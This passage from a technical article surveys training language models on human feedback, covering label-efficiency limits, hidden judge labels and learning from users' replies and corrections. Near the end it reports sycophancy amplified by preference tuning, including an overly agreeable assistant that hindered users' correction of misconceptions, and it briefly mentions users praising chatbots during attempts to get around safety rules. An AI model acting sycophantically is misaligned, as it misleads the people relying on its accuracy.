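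$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so they can't identify anything better than the best of those. Searching more answers brings diminishing returns. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9.

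If $p$ is 1 percent, a thousand comparisons support a KL of about 3.0, and 100,000 support about 7.6. A hundred times as many labels therefore allow only 2.5 times as much KL and raise the ceiling on the gain by 58 percent. Exceeding the supported KL can't raise that ceiling and risks over-optimization.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model. They used each reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The peak gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, even with noisy labels. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, but growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ did not fit. They haven't tested the rule with human labels or by training a language model on the rewards.

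If gains do grow with $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling a gain means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. Any method that improves faster will have an enormous label-saving ratio over a fixed batch, which helps explain the large savings projected for online loops. The rule applies to comparisons chosen in advance, not to new comparisons between the latest answers of a changing model. Using a judge to turn 500 human labels into 50,000 leaves $M$ at 500, so it adds nothing beyond what the judge knows from other sources.

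### The judge's own labels

A model judge's knowledge often depends on earlier human work. The PaLM 2 judges had learned to follow instructions but had not gone through reinforcement learning, so the uncounted human labels used to train them were probably mostly demonstrations. In the self-rewarding experiment, the new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat, which was trained with over a million human annotations. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to label their pairs, and OpenAI hasn't published how many comparisons went into training it. The smallest judge that Afzali and colleagues used, OPT-125M, had only gone through pretraining, so their count of human comparisons for that judge is nearly complete.

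One way to count the hidden labels is to divide them among the projects that use the judge:

$$N_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{new}} + \frac{H}{U}$$

Here $N_{\text{new}}$ is the number of labels people provide for the new task, $H$ is the number used to build the judge, and $U$ is the number of projects that share the judge. A judge built from a million comparisons adds 1,000 labels to each project's total if a thousand projects share it, but a million if only one project uses it.

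A team that already has a suitable judge can fairly leave out $H$ if it gives the baseline the same help. A team with access to GPT-4o could also use it to write demonstrations, so the comparison should include SFT on those demonstrations. Leaving out $H$ is not fair when the judge was trained on labels for the same task, or when the claim is about the total human judgment the task requires. If Ines uses a ready-made judge, she can leave out the comparisons that trained it to recognize a polite email, but she has to count those that train it to prefer emails with the date first.

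## Learning from users' replies and corrections

People who use a model for real work correct it by rephrasing a request, pointing out a mistake or asking for something shorter, and nobody has to pay them to do it. In March 2026, researchers reported that training on such replies improved four open models on a standard test of answer quality. When another team tried the same method in August, it made two models worse. Many replies contain nothing a model can use, so these methods usually train on tens of thousands of them.

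### What one reply can teach

Suppose Ines asks for an email telling Mr Okafor that the translation will come on Thursday. The model's draft opens with "there is a delay with the translation" and gives the date in the second sentence. She replies, "Put the date first," and the model writes a second draft that does. A developer can train on this exchange in three ways:

| What the reply becomes | Training data | What training does |
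|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | The request and the second draft | SFT makes the second draft more probable |
| A comparison | The request and both drafts, with the second as winner | DPO makes the second draft more probable relative to the first |
| A direct signal | The request, the first draft and the reply | Each word of the first draft becomes more or less probable, depending on how well it fits the reply |

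In each case, the model learns to answer the original request without seeing the reply, so that Ines doesn't have to ask next time. If she had corrected the draft by hand, as participants in the DITTO study could, her version would be an ordinary demonstration.

### Training on hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use replies as a direct signal. Their method relies on the fact that models often answer better once they have read a complaint. After the user's reply $o$ arrives, the model goes back over its answer $y$ and recomputes the probability of each token with the reply in view. If token $i$ had probability $p_i$ before the reply and has $q_i$ now, its score is

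$$A_i = \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Tokens with positive scores become more probable and those with negative scores less so. With invented probabilities, the scores for the word after "Dear Mr Okafor," might look like this:

| Next word | Probability without the reply | Probability with "Put the date first" in view | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I", as in "I hope this email finds you well" | 30% | 5% | −1.8 |
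| "there", as in "there is a delay" | 20% | 2% | −2.3 |
| "the", as in "the translation will reach you on Thursday" | 25% | 60% | +0.9 |

On average over the model's own answers, these updates minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\big)$$

where the bar marks probabilities that stay fixed during the update. This is the self-distillation described earlier for expert answers, with a user's reply in place of the expert's answer. If the reply has nothing to do with the answer, the two sets of probabilities are nearly equal and the model hardly changes. In one of the paper's examples, a user who had asked for an email went on to ask what 27 times 4 is, and the scores stayed close to zero.

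The paper also derives that, under idealized assumptions, an answer's average score equals the user's hidden reward for it minus a correction, $\log Z(x,y)$. Unlike the term that cancels in DPO, this correction depends on the answer as well as the prompt. If an answer had a reward of ten whatever the user said next, its correction would also be ten and its score would be zero, so the derivation doesn't guarantee that training raises the reward.

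The training data came from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a subset of about 20,000 conversations selected for signs of feedback. About 14,000 of them contained a follow-up message, which gave some 50,000 sets of a prompt, an answer and a reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the data was off-policy. The models had already learned to follow instructions:

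| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, before and after | IFEval, before and after | Arena-Hard, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9%, 46.1% | 81.9%, 83.2% | 9.0%, 7.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3%, 51.9% | 83.9%, 85.0% | 14.0%, 15.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 34.3%, 35.2% | 80.2%, 80.6% | 2.4%, 2.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 50.4%, 51.8% | 80.2%, 80.4% | 1.7%, 2.0% |

Only the 8-point gain for Qwen3-4B is large, and the Olmo gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. With 14,000 random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B reached 50.7 percent on AlpacaEval, and its Arena-Hard score fell to 13.4.

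As a check, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with SFT on the answers in the same conversations, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 18.9 percent. This rules out imitation of the logged answers as the source of the gains, but it doesn't show how SFT on good answers to the same prompts would have done. The logged answers were a poor set of demonstrations, since some came from older, weaker models and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

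### Rewrites and user histories

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turned users' replies in WildChat into comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B used the user's reply to revise each criticized answer, and the revision became the preferred answer in a DPO pair. A model also summarized each user's past messages as a short profile of preferences, which was added to the prompt during training.

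The paper's second method doesn't need users to reply to the answers it trains on. The model generates 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them using the user's profile, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair.

For evaluation, an OpenAI model read each test user's profile and judged whether that user would prefer the new answer to ChatGPT's original one. The last column gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which involves no user profiles:

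| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Win rate for the user | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| DPO, answers rewritten without seeing the reply | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| DPO, answers rewritten with the reply in view | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Online DPO, reward model without profiles | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Online DPO, reward model with profiles | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Training on user-guided rewrites gained 19.5 points, of which about 14 could be gained by rewriting answers without the user's reply. The replies added the other 6 or so points, and almost nothing on AlpacaEval. Users' histories also contributed less than a point to the 77.9 percent result. The rest came from online training with a reward model, and the counts of user feedback don't include the labels used to train that model. Ten people also compared answers, and they preferred the model trained on user-guided rewrites to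 the original Llama 72.6 percent of the time.

Jin and colleagues also tried SFT on the winning answers from the same pairs. It did worse than both preference-tuning methods on both kinds of evaluation. This baseline is much fairer than SFT on the logged answers, but the comparison measures only the gain at a fixed number of conversations.

The users in this experiment had been replying to ChatGPT, but the researchers had Llama write new answers for the conversations to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. Some of the users' complaints may therefore concern faults that Llama's answers didn't have, which could be one reason why filtering mattered so much. User-guided rewrites improved the win rate for users by 23.4 points when a reward model removed bad pairs, but by only 2.5 points without filtering.

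In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out the first wrong step in each of 10,000 math solutions, and training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. But this feedback still required human work, because the simulated users relied on annotators' marks on every step to locate the mistakes.

### Rewrites by a stronger model

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, provide a tougher SFT baseline. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 prompts, then trained two older models on these answers with SFT. In one version, GPT-4o-mini saw the user's complaint, and in the others it saw only the request. They also tried KTO on the original answers, treating those that drew praise as good and those that drew complaints as bad. The results for WildChat were as follows, with GPT-4 as the judge:

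| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna 7B | MT-Bench, Mistral 7B | WildBench, Vicuna 7B | WildBench, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.1 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.2 | 5.1 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| SFT, random prompts | 6.2 | 6.0 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| SFT, prompts that drew complaints | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| SFT, same prompts, complaint in view | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

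Seeing the complaint helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but hurt on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests. Plain SFT on answers to random prompts did best there. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the requests less closely. For a team with access to a stronger model, training on that model's answers to ordinary prompts may be simpler and better than training on users' replies.

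### Limiting a correction to where it applies

A wish from one conversation can also become a habit in all of them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to prevent this by splitting each reply into parts and sorting them by how they relate to the request. Suppose the model forgets the date, and Ines replies that the email must say Thursday, that she'd like it without the pleasantries, and that she also needs a packing list:

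| Part of the reply | Type | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| The email must say Thursday | Requirement: every valid answer has to meet it | Changes the model's default behavior |
| No pleasantries | Refinement: a valid answer could do without it | Teaches a second component when to suggest a change |
| A packing list | Unrelated to the original request | None |

The method trains two small add-ons to a frozen model. The first learns requirements by hindsight training, with an extra penalty that holds it near the original model. At each token it minimizes

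$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_H)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_B)$$

where $p$ is the trained model's distribution, $p_H$ is the original model's with the requirements in view, and $p_B$ is the original model's without them. The minimum is at $p\propto p_H^{1/(1+\lambda)}\,p_B^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$. With the paper's $\lambda=0.5$, the model therefore aims to move two thirds of the way toward hindsight, measured in log-probability.

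The second add-on reads the request and the finished answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change for the first add-on to make. It is never given the user's reply, and its training targets exclude changes that depend on an unstated personal preference. The method could therefore learn that busy managers need short emails, but it isn't designed to learn an individual's tastes, such as Ines's dislike of pleasantries.

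Li and colleagues trained on 15,000 pieces of real feedback from WildChat. For SFT, the model rewrote each answer using the user's reply, then trained on its own rewrites. DPO used the same rewrites as the preferred answers and the original answers as the rejected ones.

| Training | IFEval, Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0, Qwen3-8B | IFEval, Ministral 3 14B | AlpacaEval 2.0, Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
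| None | 82.6% | 44.5% | 65.9% | 63.8% |
| SFT on rewrites | 81.8% | 43.4% | 64.7% | 62.5% |
| DPO on rewrites and originals | 82.0% | 43.8% | 65.0% | 62.9% |
| Hindsight training on whole replies | 79.8% | 41.8% | 63.5% | 60.8% |
| Requirements only | 84.4% | 47.0% | 67.3% | 64.3% |
| Requirements and refinements in one add-on | 82.9% | 44.6% | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| Full method | 86.4% | 47.7% | 69.7% | 66.4% |

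The full method beat SFT on the same conversations by 4 to 5 points, but SFT did worse than no training at all. This may be partly because SFT and DPO used a learning rate 25 times that of the new method. The full method also lets the model edit its answers, an advantage the baselines don't have. Training on requirements alone still improved both models without this editing step.

The two rows above the full method are the most direct test of the main idea. Adding refinements to the model's default behavior erased most of the gain for Qwen but slightly helped Ministral, so the case for keeping refinements separate from default behavior is weaker than it appears from the full method's lead.

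Hindsight training on whole replies, the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, performed worst for both models. Qwen3-8B lost 2.8 points on AlpacaEval in Li and colleagues' experiment, but gained 2.6 in the March experiment. Li and colleagues used a different selection of conversations and trained only a small add-on, but it isn't clear why either change would turn a gain into a loss.

### Whether a model judge could replace users

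If a model judge could find the same faults as users, there would be little reason to collect their replies. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this with 2,000 answers in which a model had planted an error, such as a swapped cause and effect or a missing condition in a database command. Two models tried to repair each answer, with and without a simulated user comment that explained the fix. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints. These are the shares of faults repaired:

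| | Planted errors, no comment | Planted errors, comment | Real complaints, no comment | Real complaints, comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

Telling a model the solution naturally helps, but a comment that said only that something was wrong also raised the repair rate for planted errors, by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

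The researchers then took the cases in which only the repair made with the comment had worked and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which repair was better, counting ties as misses. For planted errors, it picked the working repair 55 percent of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had made the repairs and 81 percent when Qwen had. For real complaints, it did so 34 and 54 percent of the time, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have trouble detecting errors that a similar model can't fix alone. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's repairs, it was right 88 percent of the time on errors it could fix without the comment and 72 percent on those it needed the comment to fix.

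Gemini fixed most planted errors with no help, so a model judge could replace users for many faults, but it is least reliable where a user's comment matters most. The evidence is weaker for real complaints than for planted errors, because on real complaints a human annotator and the model that judged whether a repair had worked agreed only slightly better than chance. The experiment also involved no training.

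These results suggest that filtering with a reward model, as Jin and colleagues did, may discard some genuine corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also argue that biased judges explain why user feedback performed poorly in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, but that can't be the whole explanation. Even when Liu and colleagues included the complaint in their reward model's input, the model scored the answer written with the complaint in view higher only 48 percent of the time.

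### How many replies are usable

Estimates of how often users give feedback depend on what counts as feedback. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the messages in WildChat and reported that 36 percent of follow-ups retry an earlier request with some feedback. Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 30 of the second messages. Many messages are ambiguous. *UPSHIFT* (2026) points out that a follow-up may advance the task instead of revising the answer, and that users also change their minds.

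Even clear feedback may not be usable. Li and colleagues used a model to check whether each reply was relevant, supported by the answer, specific and possible to act on. Only 50 percent of real replies passed, compared with 97 percent of simulated ones, so experiments with simulated users probably make learning from replies look easier than it is. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that 48 percent of the real feedback they extracted would apply to anyone making the same request. The rest included individual preferences, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

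Programs also make mistakes in identifying feedback. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for feedback in whole conversations, 61 percent of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36 percent of all the messages that did.

Praise is rare and unreliable. It makes up 1.25 percent of messages in WildChat, partly because satisfied users tend to leave. In a second collection, from a site where people test chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that many of the prompts followed by praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users were praising the model to encourage it to go on.

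The number of people replying also matters. With equal amounts of data, Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10. Signals other than text could supplement written replies. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues used mouse movements and gaze to raise a reward model's accuracy from 55 to 64 percent, but this required 59 crowdworkers with webcams. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) extracted more than 170,000 pieces of feedback from chats and found that newer conversations tend to contain more feedback.

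### Agreement and accuracy

A user can also be wrong. Suppose the model correctly gives a contract's end date as 14 March, but the user insists on the 15th. Conditioning on that reply might lower the model's probability for "14" from 90 to 30 percent. Hindsight training would then give the correct date a score of −1.1 and make it less probable for everyone who asks. A rewrite would do similar damage by putting the wrong date in the preferred answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from manipulation. Their Qwen3-8B model did no worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but that test doesn't include users who dispute the answers.

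Ordinary preference tuning has the same weakness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that it makes a model more agreeable when agreeable answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards. The paper also cites a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed a released model's change for the worse to giving too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked. Users may not notice the problem. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an experiment in which an overly agreeable assistant made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task.

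Sorting replies by type helps only partly. Li and colleagues' method ignores requests that conflict with the task, but it relies on the original model to detect false corrections. Where facts matter, a developer would need to check corrections against an outside source before training on them.

### Free labels, many examples

Learning from replies needs no paid labels, so if only those count, its label-saving ratio over SFT on paid demonstrations is infinite wherever it performs as well as SFT. But it can require many interactions. Kleine Buening and colleagues used 50,000 to raise Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval win rate by 2.6 points. WildFeedback keeps only about 3 percent of the conversations in WildChat, so its 20,000 examples came from well over half a million conversations. At ten follow-up messages a day, Ines would need almost 14 years to produce 50,000 interactions. A company with millions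 of users could collect that many in a day, but someone starting a new service could not.

Adapting to one person's style may take far fewer replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to simulate a user who wanted short, casual summaries for beginners. After training on 50 replies, Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 85 percent of the time, and after 200 replies, more than 95 percent. When the researchers reversed the simulated user's preferences, the model soon adapted.

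This simulated user was unusually helpful because it commented only on the style it had been assigned, and the same model judged the results against the same description. Putting that description in Qwen3-4B's prompt worked about as well as training. If Ines can describe what she wants, one sentence in her prompt could replace 50 corrections.
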